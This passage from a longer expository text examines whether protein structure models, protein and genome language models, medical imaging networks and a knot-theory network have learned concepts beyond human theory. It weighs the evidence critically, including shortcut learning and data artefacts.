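The researchers gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and a decoy, a candidate shape that could be close to the true one or far from it. They supplied the decoy as a template, an input meant for known structures of related proteins. In early trials, AlphaFold was overconfident about decoys whose sequences closely matched the target's, so the researchers blanked out the decoy's sequence and hid most of the atoms that would have revealed it.

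AlphaFold then produced a structure of its own, along with two confidence scores. One of them, pLDDT, estimates how accurate the structure is locally, and the other, pTM, how accurate it is overall. The researchers scored each decoy by

$$\text{score} = \text{pLDDT}\times\text{pTM}\times\text{TM}(\text{decoy},\ \text{output})$$

where TM measures the similarity of two structures on a scale from 0 to 1. The last factor lowers the score if AlphaFold's output has moved away from the decoy, since its confidence then applies to a different shape. With invented numbers, a good decoy might score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.68 and a poor one 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21.

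The main test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. It compared AlphaFold with Rosetta's formula and with DeepAccNet, a network built to estimate the accuracy of protein structures.

| Method | Average rank correlation with the decoys' true quality | Average quality (TM) of the decoy ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta | 0.760 | 0.901 |

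Without a decoy or an alignment, AlphaFold predicted these proteins' structures poorly, with an average TM of 0.408, even though it could recognise a good shape when given one. This counts against simple recall, because a program that had memorised the shapes should have been able to produce them from the sequence. A decoy close to the true structure might still have triggered a partial match to a structure from training, so the researchers repeated the test on proteins from CASP14, a 2020 prediction contest. AlphaFold judged the candidates better than every method entered for that task.

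Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function and needs an alignment of related sequences mainly to find the right region to search. In this view, the alignment works a little like the policy network in a Go program, which suggests where to look, and the learned function works like the value network. They also joined two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose shapes and the other to score them. With no alignment, this wider search raised the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins.

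"Energy" here means a score that is best near the protein's true shape, not a physical quantity. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) supports this distinction. It finds that AlphaFold's scores for how proteins bind to LC8, a protein with many partners, correlated with binding strengths measured in the laboratory, but concludes that the learned energy function is unlikely to resemble nature's except near its minima, the most stable arrangements.

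### Filling in hidden amino acids

Protein language models learn from sequences alone. Models in the ESM series, which began at Meta, are trained by hiding about 15% of the amino acids in a sequence and predicting them from the rest (*Integrating Protein Language Models with Multimodal Embeddings to Accelerate Function Prediction*, 2026). In the invented family above, a network that receives a K at position 2 should predict an E at position 5. After training on millions of sequences, the weights contain much of the information that AlphaFold gets from an alignment. ESMFold adds a second network, trained on known structures, that predicts a protein's shape from ESM-2's activations.

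ESM-type models never receive a protein structure during their own training, yet some of their attention weights reflect it. An attention weight sets how strongly one position in the sequence influences the processing of another. *From conservation scores to language models* (2026), a review, reports that up to 63% of the high-confidence weights in some models connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. The review cautions that this is a correlation, so, like a successful probe, it does not show that the network uses the information.

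### Features that match known biology

Several teams have applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, to ESM-2. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, used a small version with six layers of 320 neurons and extracted 10,240 features from each layer. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts annotate proteins with details such as binding sites. Their measure of a match was

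$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

Here $p$ is the share of a feature's activations that fall on amino acids with the annotation, and $r$ is the share of annotated regions in which the feature activates at least once. Counting whole regions avoids penalizing features that activate on only a few positions in each region. For example, one feature activates on only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase, an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. It activates on 1.1% of the annotated amino acids but in all 45 of the enzymes in the test set.

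A feature counted as a match if its $F_1$ was above 0.5, which is a low threshold. A feature that finds every region with the concept passes with a precision just over one third, so almost two thirds of its activations can fall outside the concept.

| What the researchers compared with Swiss-Prot | Matches in the best layer | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons of ESM-2 | 46 | 15 |
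| Autoencoder features of ESM-2 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Autoencoder features after shuffling ESM-2's weights | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled control shows that the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. It does not address the problem with random directions that Shi and colleagues describe, because Simon and Zou scrambled the protein model and then trained the autoencoder normally. They also trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one that best matched known concepts. This is a sensible way to show that the network contains biological information, but it favours features that people have already named.

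Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, studied a much larger ESM-2 with 650 million weights. Many of their features responded strongly to a single protein family. One activated on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down antibiotics, and only weakly on similar helices elsewhere.

Adams and colleagues also trained probes on the features to predict where in the cell a protein ends up. Among the most useful features for predicting the nucleus was one that recognises a known signal that directs proteins there. The signal consists of two short clusters of positively charged amino acids, and the feature activates on both regardless of the distance between them. Adams and colleagues argue that if biologists had not known about this kind of signal, the probe would have given them a strong hypothesis. That is plausible,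 but they chose which layers to discuss partly because the features there were easy to interpret. Someone who did not already know about the signal would have had to pick this feature out from others that yield no useful hypothesis.

Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) found features for particular protein families and for functions such as the perception of smell and taste (*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*). Many of these features matched terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do.

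These matches do not show whether ESM-2 uses the features. Simon and Zou tested this with three features that activate on repeats like those in collagen, where every third amino acid is a glycine. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence containing a glycine, hid the amino acid three places further along, and strengthened the features only at the visible glycine. The predicted probability of a glycine at the hidden place rose. Strengthening features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers intervened. This is evidence that ESM-2 uses the repeat features, though biochemists have long known the pattern.

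Laboratory measurements give some further support. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) studied mutations that replace one amino acid with another. Proteins tended to lose more function in laboratory tests when a mutation weakened features that match known annotations at more positions. The researchers did not train the features on those tests, but they had selected features that match annotations, so the result is evidence that the model encodes known concepts, not new ones.

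### One feature from discovery to database check

The most complete example in *InterPLM* is feature 939 from the fourth layer. It activates on a single amino acid within the Nudix box, a short pattern that helps certain enzymes hold a metal ion. Simon and Zou looked at the proteins that activated it most strongly, and Swiss-Prot recorded a Nudix box in all but one, a protein with the database code B2GFH1.

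That exception could have been a false positive or a label missing from the database. The sequence around the activated position closely resembled the labelled proteins. InterPro, a database that sorts proteins into families, also had a reference to a Nudix motif there, so the activation was correct and the label was missing.

The InterPro check shows only that the motif occurs somewhere in the protein. InterPro assigns proteins to families largely by comparing sequence patterns, so the check is not a laboratory test of whether this amino acid holds a metal ion. Biologists also already knew what a Nudix box was, so the feature added one protein to a known category.

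Another feature activates next to the places where a group of bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and a magnesium ion. Swiss-Prot marks those places in only a few of the enzymes, so the feature suggests where they are in the rest. Simon and Zou say these suggestions still need validation.

### A virus detector in a genome model

Genome models apply the same approach to DNA. The paper introducing Evo 2, one of the largest, reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on the model learned a feature that activates on prophages, even though nobody had labelled them for the model. Prophages are viruses whose DNA sits inside the genome of a bacterium.

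*LAMBDA* (2026), a benchmark for finding prophages, tested whether the feature generalises by running it on new genomes. It picked out the viral regions cleanly in some genomes, but in others it produced a noisy signal or activated in places with no virus. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while a classifier trained on Evo 2 scored 0.680.

A score that close to the classifier's is good for a feature that nobody trained for the task. But the name "prophage feature" describes it accurately only in some genomes. The feature may respond to something that often accompanies viral DNA. If so, a few clear examples would have made it look more precise than it is.

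### Features without a name

Fewer than 20% of the features in *InterPLM* have a Swiss-Prot concept as a label. Any new biological concepts would be among the unlabeled features, but a feature can also lack a label for less interesting reasons.

Protein databases are incomplete. A feature in *InterPLM* detects a hexapeptide beta helix, a coil built from repeats of six amino acids. Swiss-Prot has no annotation for this structure, although biologists already know about it. Short functional motifs are especially hard to catalogue, because researchers must find several regions that do the same job and then align them. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (2025) notes that the main database of such motifs in animals, plants and fungi contained only about 350 as of 2025.

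The autoencoder can also create features. Adams and colleagues got more family-specific features when they made the autoencoder larger or allowed fewer features to be active at once. It can also split one feature of the network into several, so 8,000 unlabelled features may represent fewer than 8,000 unknown ideas.

Simon and Zou asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to describe 1,200 features from examples of proteins that activate them. Claude then used each description, together with database records, to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and the descriptions worked about as well for features that Swiss-Prot doesn't cover. But Claude wrote the descriptions in the existing vocabulary of biology, so a feature that fits its description well is probably a combination of things people can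 already name. A feature that stands for a new category would probably get a poor description and look like noise.

The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* quotes a scientist named Fraser, who doubts that anyone can easily work out what such features reveal. He objects that using one AI to interpret another only produces another result to interpret.

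Adams and colleagues found the most intriguing unnamed feature. It helps predict which proteins end up in a cell membrane, but it activates mainly on runs of the amino acid alanine, which have no known role in getting proteins there. The researchers suggest that it may reflect a bias in the training data, a fault in the autoencoder or in ESM-2, or an undiscovered mechanism.

### Stored patterns in place of physics

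*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) gives a more modest account of what ESM-2 has learned. Ovchinnikov, a coauthor, had earlier argued that AlphaFold learned an energy function. The paper's method extracts coevolution from the model without training anything on structures. It replaces each amino acid in a sequence with every alternative and records how the model's predictions change at all the other positions. For a protein of 100 amino acids, that means 2,000 versions of the sequence. If changing position 2 strongly alters the prediction at position 5, the model has linked the two positions.

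They also tested how much of the sequence ESM-2 needs to predict that two positions touch. They concluded from these experiments that the model had not learned the physics of protein folding, but stores common motifs and the contacts between pairs of them, and retrieves these when a familiar stretch appears.

Other results agree. Adams and colleagues found that probes for a protein's stability under heat, which should depend on its physics, relied mostly on simple counts of amino acids, such as how little glutamine the protein contains. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that these models capture which amino acids are likely in a given context but cannot infer how a set of sequences evolved from one another.

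Still, a store of motifs is more reusable than a lookup table. Unlike an entry in Thompson's chess table, a pair of motifs that ESM-2 has linked can help predict the shape of any protein that contains both, including proteins absent from training. But the link includes no reason why the motifs touch, so it is no guide to what happens when someone changes them in a way that evolution never did.

### Altered binding sites

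Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) made changes of that kind in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, which tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. These co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with a smaller molecule attached to it, which is useful for designing drugs.

One test paired CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division, with ATP, which supplies cells with energy. ATP's tail has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the enzyme hold it in place. The researchers changed all 11 amino acids in contact with ATP and ran the models again. They also simulated the physics of each altered pair to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

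| Change to the 11 amino acids | Chance that ATP stays bound, by simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in its usual place |
| All become glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | ATP in much the same place |
| All become phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site | 0% | Two models left ATP fully inside, and the others shifted it but kept it near |
| Each becomes an amino acid with opposite properties | 0% | ATP in the original site, with little change |

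The glycine result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. In the simulation, ATP still binds 42% of the time because it keeps several contacts with the protein's backbone, so a model that leaves ATP in place may be roughly right. The models' predictions in the last two rows are hard to defend. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers also tested MEK1, another enzyme, with an inhibitor, a type of molecule that includes many drugs. None of the models had trained on that structure. Three of them placed the inhibitor almost correctly and kept it there through all three changes. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced it even before the changes.

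In the largest test, researchers ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 proteins, each with its own bound molecule. Of its confident predictions, 78% placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position. After the researchers disrupted the binding site, the program still placed 42% to 52% of the molecules there, depending on the type of change.

The models did respond to some changes. In one experiment, the researchers attached methyl groups to glucose one at a time. Each group blocks a bond that holds glucose in its enzyme. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the site, while Chai-1 removed it after the first group. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with the expected response, but in their own simulation glucose was bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two, so AlphaFold 3 was closer to the simulation at the first step. When the researchers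 replaced ATP's negative tail with a positively charged one, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the site at the highest charge, and the other two models' predictions barely changed.

They trace the failures to the inputs. Changing 11 amino acids out of several hundred hardly affects a search for related proteins, so the models receive nearly the same alignment and templates, which match a family that binds ATP at this site. Almost every natural member of the family does bind ATP there, since an enzyme that lost this ability would usually stop working and be eliminated by natural selection. As with KataGo's rings, the training data contain few cases where the shortcut of recognizing the family gives a different answer from the real concept. A laboratory can deliberately create such cases by redesigning an enzyme.

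Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the conclusion depends on simulations, which have their own errors. For a site packed with bulky amino acids, though, the simulated result is consistent with basic chemistry.

### Changing nearly half of a protein

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins with badly mismatched ones, mainly near the middle of the chain, and compared AlphaFold 3's new predictions with its original ones. With 40% of the amino acids replaced, the predictions for single-chain proteins still kept the same overall fold on average. With 20% replaced, AlphaFold 3's mean confidence was 0.62, still above the usual threshold of 0.6.

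Some natural proteins switch to a different fold when particular amino acids change. Feldman and colleagues altered those amino acids in 15 such proteins, and AlphaFold 3 mostly kept predicting the original fold. This is the strongest part of the study, because experiments had already shown that the shape changes. For the 200 proteins, the study compared AlphaFold 3's predictions only with its own earlier ones, and no one knows whether or how the mutated chains would fold. Many probably would not fold at all, which AlphaFold can indicate only through low confidence.

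Dependence on the alignment seems to explain AlphaFold 3's insensitivity to amino acid changes better than reliance on memorised structures, which Feldman and colleagues suspect. AlphaFold 3 was equally insensitive to changes in proteins with and without a close relative in its training data, whereas copying from memory should have made a difference. ESMFold works without an alignment, and its predictions changed sharply when between 20% and 40% of the amino acids were replaced. For one protein with 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3's new prediction had a TM-score of 0.753 to its original, and ESMFold's had 0.293. ESMFold is therefore more sensitive to the sequence, though not necessarily more correct.

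These results are compatible with those of Roney and Ovchinnikov, who gave AlphaFold 2 no alignment, so its score had to come from how well the sequence fitted the shape. In the mutation tests, AlphaFold 3 could use evidence about the protein's family, which seems to outweigh any mismatch between sequence and shape. A model can therefore contain a useful energy function that has little influence on its predictions.

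### Structure beyond human theory

The phrase "structure beyond human theory" fits protein models best when it refers to their predictions. No human-written formula predicts the shapes of natural proteins from their sequences as accurately as AlphaFold does, and its learned score ranks candidate shapes better than Rosetta's hand-made one. People know the physical laws behind folding well but lack a calculation they can carry out. The models' predictions for the altered binding sites violate some of the simplest of these laws. In the two-circle diagram, a chemist's knowledge that like charges repel is therefore still partly in H−M.

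Calling these features superhuman concepts is mostly a guess. An unnamed feature might be a mechanism nobody has found, a known motif missing from a database, or a product of the autoencoder's settings, and a high activation looks the same in all three cases. Gujral describes discovering new biology as a future possibility. He told MIT News, in *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, that when models get much more powerful, "you could learn more biology than you already know" by opening them up.

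The closest approach so far may be *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026), a study of nanobodies (small antibody fragments). Model features linked to high melting temperatures corresponded to known stabilising elements, such as chemical bridges between parts of the chain, and to amino acids that nobody had previously connected with stability. The study treats these amino acids as candidates. If confirmed, they would be useful new facts about what stabilises a nanobody, but not a new category.

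To count as a new biological concept, a feature would have to pass an experiment that could have refuted it, and none of the features in these studies has. The alanine feature would be a reasonable one to test first. A laboratory could replace the runs of alanine in several proteins that activate the feature, leave similar proteins unchanged for comparison, and see which ones still reach the membrane.

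## Medical signals that doctors had not noticed

In medicine, researchers often know what a network has detected but not which signal it used, the reverse of the problem with unnamed protein features, where the signal is known but its meaning isn't. The network predicts something that the patient's record confirms, such as sex or race, and doctors looking at the same image can't see what reveals it.

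### Sex from a photograph of the eye

Eye doctors routinely photograph the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The photographs show the fovea, a small pit that provides the sharpest vision, and blood vessels spreading out from the optic disc, a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Eye doctors did not know that these photographs differ between men and women.

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017), a Google study published in a journal in 2018, showed that a neural network can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. The team trained the network on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. It predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 in both groups. This means that if someone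 picks one man and one woman at random, the network gives the man's photograph the higher "male" score 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Both test groups came from the same two sources as the training photographs. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Other teams have since built networks that can do the task, though less well. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a 2024 review, gives an AUC of 0.93 for a network by Korot and colleagues and 0.80 for one by Munk and colleagues. Korot's network classified 86.5% of photographs correctly, but only 78.6% of those from elsewhere.

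Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, but the team made them with separate, weaker networks, so they are only indirect evidence about the network that scored 0.97. Korot's network relied on the fovea instead. Attention maps also show only location, so they can't distinguish a difference in the optic disc's size from a difference in its colour.

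### From a heat map to a lesson

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to predict sex from retinal photographs. They used only 3,306 photographs, and the network reached an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They then studied its attention maps, along with photographs altered so that the network would classify them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper optic disc. The team used these images only as a source of hypotheses and wrote 14, each about something a program could measure.

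They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine held up. Five of those nine held up again on 400 more. The table lists seven of the nine, with the difference between the sexes in standard deviations.

| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Number of branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
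| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| Darkness of the ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |

Men had the higher values. With only 100 photographs, a difference has to look large to pass, and some look large by chance. The second round makes the study credible, because without it the results would have included four differences that mostly disappeared. The maps had highlighted the optic disc, but its area, brightness and sharpness all failed, and only the ring around it passed.

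The study confirmed five differences between male and female eyes, but it did not show that the network uses them to tell the sexes apart. Nobody altered them inside the network to see whether its answers changed. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) nevertheless describes the study as revealing AI behaviours that distinguish the sexes.

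The team then tried to teach the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. Participants saw 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's and one woman's, and chose the man's. They then took a lesson of about 15 minutes that described the differences and included 50 practice pairs with the answers. On another 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, and the others' rose from 52.0% to 66.2%.

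Because the participants chose between pairs, their scores can be compared directly with an AUC. They scored about the same as the network that inspired the lesson and far below Poplin's 0.97. Most of what the best network can do therefore remains unexplained, and Delavari and colleagues say their list is incomplete.

The participants' accuracy is slightly puzzling. Based on the larger set of photographs, and assuming the measurements follow a bell curve, someone who always chose the eye with more branching points would be right about 58% of the time. Combining all five measurements perfectly would give about 65% if they were unrelated, but three of them measure nearly the same thing. Either the photographs in the quiz differed more than those 400 did, or the participants picked up something else from the practice pairs.

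Like the grandmaster study, this one had no comparison group that saw only the practice pairs, which would have helped to settle the question. It has better evidence that the experts were learning something new, though. The ophthalmologists started at chance, no better than complete beginners, whereas the grandmasters solved a quarter of AlphaZero's puzzles before any lesson. Delavari and colleagues compare the result with research on telling the sex of day-old chicks, a skill thought to need years of practice. Novices quickly matched the professionals once researchers had identified and explained the crucial feature.

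Existing medical terms may describe more of the signal than these five measurements do. Delavari and colleagues cite a study by Yamashita and colleagues that took about 40 standard measurements of the retina and, by combining those that differed between men and women, classified sex correctly 77.9% of the time. But that study did all its testing on one dataset and did not correct for the number of tests. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), based on a study in Kumejima, Japan, still called the features behind the networks' predictions elusive and compared the problem to unexplained moves by chess and Go programs.

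### Race from an X-ray

Radiologists widely believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a medical scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that standard neural networks can. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and it usually stayed high at hospitals the network had not trained on. Race was self-reported, and Gichoya and colleagues treat it as a social category, which makes a single anatomical cue unlikely.

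The researchers tested several possible explanations. The first four rows show how well each suspected cause predicted race on its own, without the image.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.95 to 0.96 |

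Networks also predicted race about equally well for men and women and across age groups, and they did well when all the images came from one scanner or one hospital. No region of the image seemed essential. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) cut chest X-rays into nine squares. Removing any one square made no difference. A network that saw only one of the top three squares still scored 0.87 or 0.88, while one that saw only the bottom middle square scored 0.60.

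The networks still worked on images filtered to leave only fine texture, even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays. Blurring reduced performance more, but results were better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

These experiments rule out each suspected cue as the sole explanation. They are much weaker evidence against a combination of many faint cues, and removing one square proves little if the other eight carry the same information. The single-hospital test is also limited, because one hospital can use the same machine differently on different patients. Gichoya and colleagues say that in two of their datasets everyone was imaged in the same places by the same process, "presumably independently of race", but later work has questioned that assumption.

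### Shortcuts in the data

An artefact here is a pattern that comes from how people collected the data rather than from the patients. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes networks that seemed to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 but had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

A network can classify most X-rays correctly by identifying the hospital instead of the disease. Suppose hospital A sends 100 X-rays, 90 of them showing pneumonia, and hospital B sends 100, 10 of them showing pneumonia. A network could use only the hospital's label in the corner of the image, classify every X-ray from A as pneumonia and every X-ray from B as healthy, and get 180 of the 200 right. But it would classify all patients at the same hospital the same way, so its AUC within each hospital would be 0.5, and it would be useless at a third hospital.

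The cue for race could be subtler than a label. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the technical conditions of imaging affect how networks predict race. It also reports that correcting for these conditions reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of diagnostic networks to miss disease more often in some groups. This strongly suggests that part of the signal is an artefact, though imaging conditions may not explain all of it.

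*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found something similar in ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex at hospitals they had not trained on, and hearts are known to differ by both. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well between hospitals. The experiments suggested that the networks had predicted other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the data, and inferred race from those. Standard heart measurements hardly vary by race, so the videos may not have contained a more direct sign of it. Chest X-rays are a different problem, though, and the networks trained on them did generalise.

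Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. This shows that the network contains information about race, but not that it uses the information to detect disease. A network trained only on everyday photographs is a useful control, because it has had no chance to learn about race from X-rays. Some networks trained to find a single disease have encoded race only about as strongly as this control.

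According to MIT News (2024), a 2024 study in Nature Medicine co-authored by Gichoya found that the diagnostic models best at predicting patients' demographics also had the largest accuracy gaps between groups. The researchers suggest that such models take "demographic shortcuts". Shortcuts would produce this correlation, but the correlation doesn't prove that the models use them.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

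The third case involves Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters built by Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to brain disease. It was trained on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical tags that help control genes. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from the fragments of DNA that dying cells shed into the blood. In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which describes how the classifier does this.

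Probes showed that the model's activations encoded both the methylation and the length of a DNA fragment. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much a slight change in each feature would shift the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. The estimate is better evidence that the model uses a feature than a successful probe is, although a direct test would change the features and rerun the model.

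Fragment length has a plausible biological meaning. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, with about 147 letters on each spool, or 167 including the linking stretch, so fragment lengths reflect how cells package and break down their DNA. Researchers already use fragment lengths to look for cancer.

Goodfire next asked whether the idea worked without the large model. It started with 2,478 candidates, seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, and kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90% of resamplings of the training data. It then built a simple formula from those 11 and tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort.

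| Measures in the formula | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the older measures. With 25 people, the first three intervals overlap so much that the apparent advantage could be due to chance.

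The formula scored 0.51 on patients with Parkinson's disease, and Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. But a formula that relied on an artefact of how clinics handled the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on Parkinson's data. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect "artifacts of data collection", and says that validation in larger groups is under way.

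All of this comes from the developers. Goodfire's website describes Prima Mente as a customer that wants to move towards approval by the US drug regulator. Its *Life Sciences* page calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model, a much stronger claim than the "early proof-of-concept" in the technical account. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's 89% of the time, but that figure is for the whole model, and the article draws on an interview with a co-founder. No independent team appears to have tested the fragment-length finding.

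### Concept or artefact

The retina and blood findings are new links between quantities that scientists could already measure. Doctors had counted vessel branches before, and cancer researchers had measured DNA fragments. For X-rays, nobody can name the quantity behind the prediction, so the only new knowledge is that the prediction is possible.

Of these signals, people have learned to see only the retinal one. The Alzheimer's signal was turned into a formula with 11 terms, which a clinic could use without anyone learning to see the signal. No one has learned to see the signal the X-ray networks use or expressed it as a formula. Gichoya and colleagues warn that, as a result, if a network misclassified every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images would have no way to notice.

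A signal that people can't explain is not necessarily an artefact. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites a network that predicted from knee X-rays how much pain patients felt, which offered a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. Accuracy at a new hospital doesn't prove that a signal is real, because hospitals in one country may share the practices that create an artefact.

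A better test keeps the patient the same and changes how the data are produced. A hospital could X-ray volunteers on different settings, or a laboratory could split each blood sample and process the halves differently. If the prediction changes with the settings or processing, it is an artefact. Gichoya and colleagues came close to this test when they tested networks on digitised copies of chest X-rays. Accuracy dropped but stayed above chance, though the copies still contained any traces the original settings had left in the images.

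Even a signal that proved real might not be a concept, in the sense of a reusable unit of knowledge. If a network predicts race from X-rays by adding up hundreds of faint cues, each cue may be real, but there is no single idea to extract or teach. The retinal differences are closer to concepts because people can describe each one and look for it in a new eye. But each difference is small, and a "male retina" may be only a loose collection of them. Fragment length is the most concept-like because it is a single quantity with a known physical basis, but it has the weakest evidence of being real. The evidence of a signal is strongest for race in X-rays, where no one can point to a concept.

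## Mathematical patterns and proofs found by machines

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a pattern found by a neural network always holds, whereas testing a pattern in medical images on more patients can only add evidence that it is real. The best-known example comes from *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), a Nature paper by Alex Davies, colleagues at DeepMind and several university mathematicians.

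### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends the string without cutting it. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra, while others come from geometry. For a large class of knots, the space around the string has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, in which lengths and volumes have definite values. Nobody knew of a connection between the signature and this geometry.

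Davies and colleagues computed both kinds of invariant for a large collection of knots and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric ones. The network did far better than chance, which suggested a connection. They then used attribution, which measures how strongly a small change in each input affects the network's error, averaged over many knots. Three geometric invariants had the strongest effect, and a second network given only those three did nearly as well.

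All three describe the surface of a thin tube around the string. In this geometry the surface is flat, like a parallelogram with its opposite sides glued together. One side, the meridian, goes once around the string, and the other, the longitude, runs along it. In the complex plane, the sides are represented by the numbers $\mu$ and $\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ can be chosen to be real, the pair amounts to three real numbers.

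The network's prediction depended on these numbers in a complicated way. The mathematicians noticed that one combination made the relationship simple:

$$\text{slope}(K)=\mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

Re means the real part. For example, if $\lambda$ is 10 and $\mu$ is 0.5 + i (invented numbers), then $\lambda/\mu$ is 4 − 8i and the slope is 4. The signature is usually about half the slope, so this knot's signature should be close to 2. Davies and colleagues called $\mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$ the natural slope. Geometrically, a straight path that leaves the meridian at a right angle travels along the tube until it meets the meridian again, and the slope is the number of turns around the string that separate this path from the longitude.

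They conjectured that twice the signature, $2\sigma(K)$, never differs from the slope by more than a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets agreed. The mathematicians then built counterexamples from braids of a special form, so the conjecture was false. To repair it, they added the injectivity radius, another of the inputs that attribution had ranked highly, and proved that some constant $c$ satisfies

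$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|\ \le\ c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^{3}}$$

for every hyperbolic knot. The injectivity radius, inj, is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path, so the theorem allows a larger gap for such knots.

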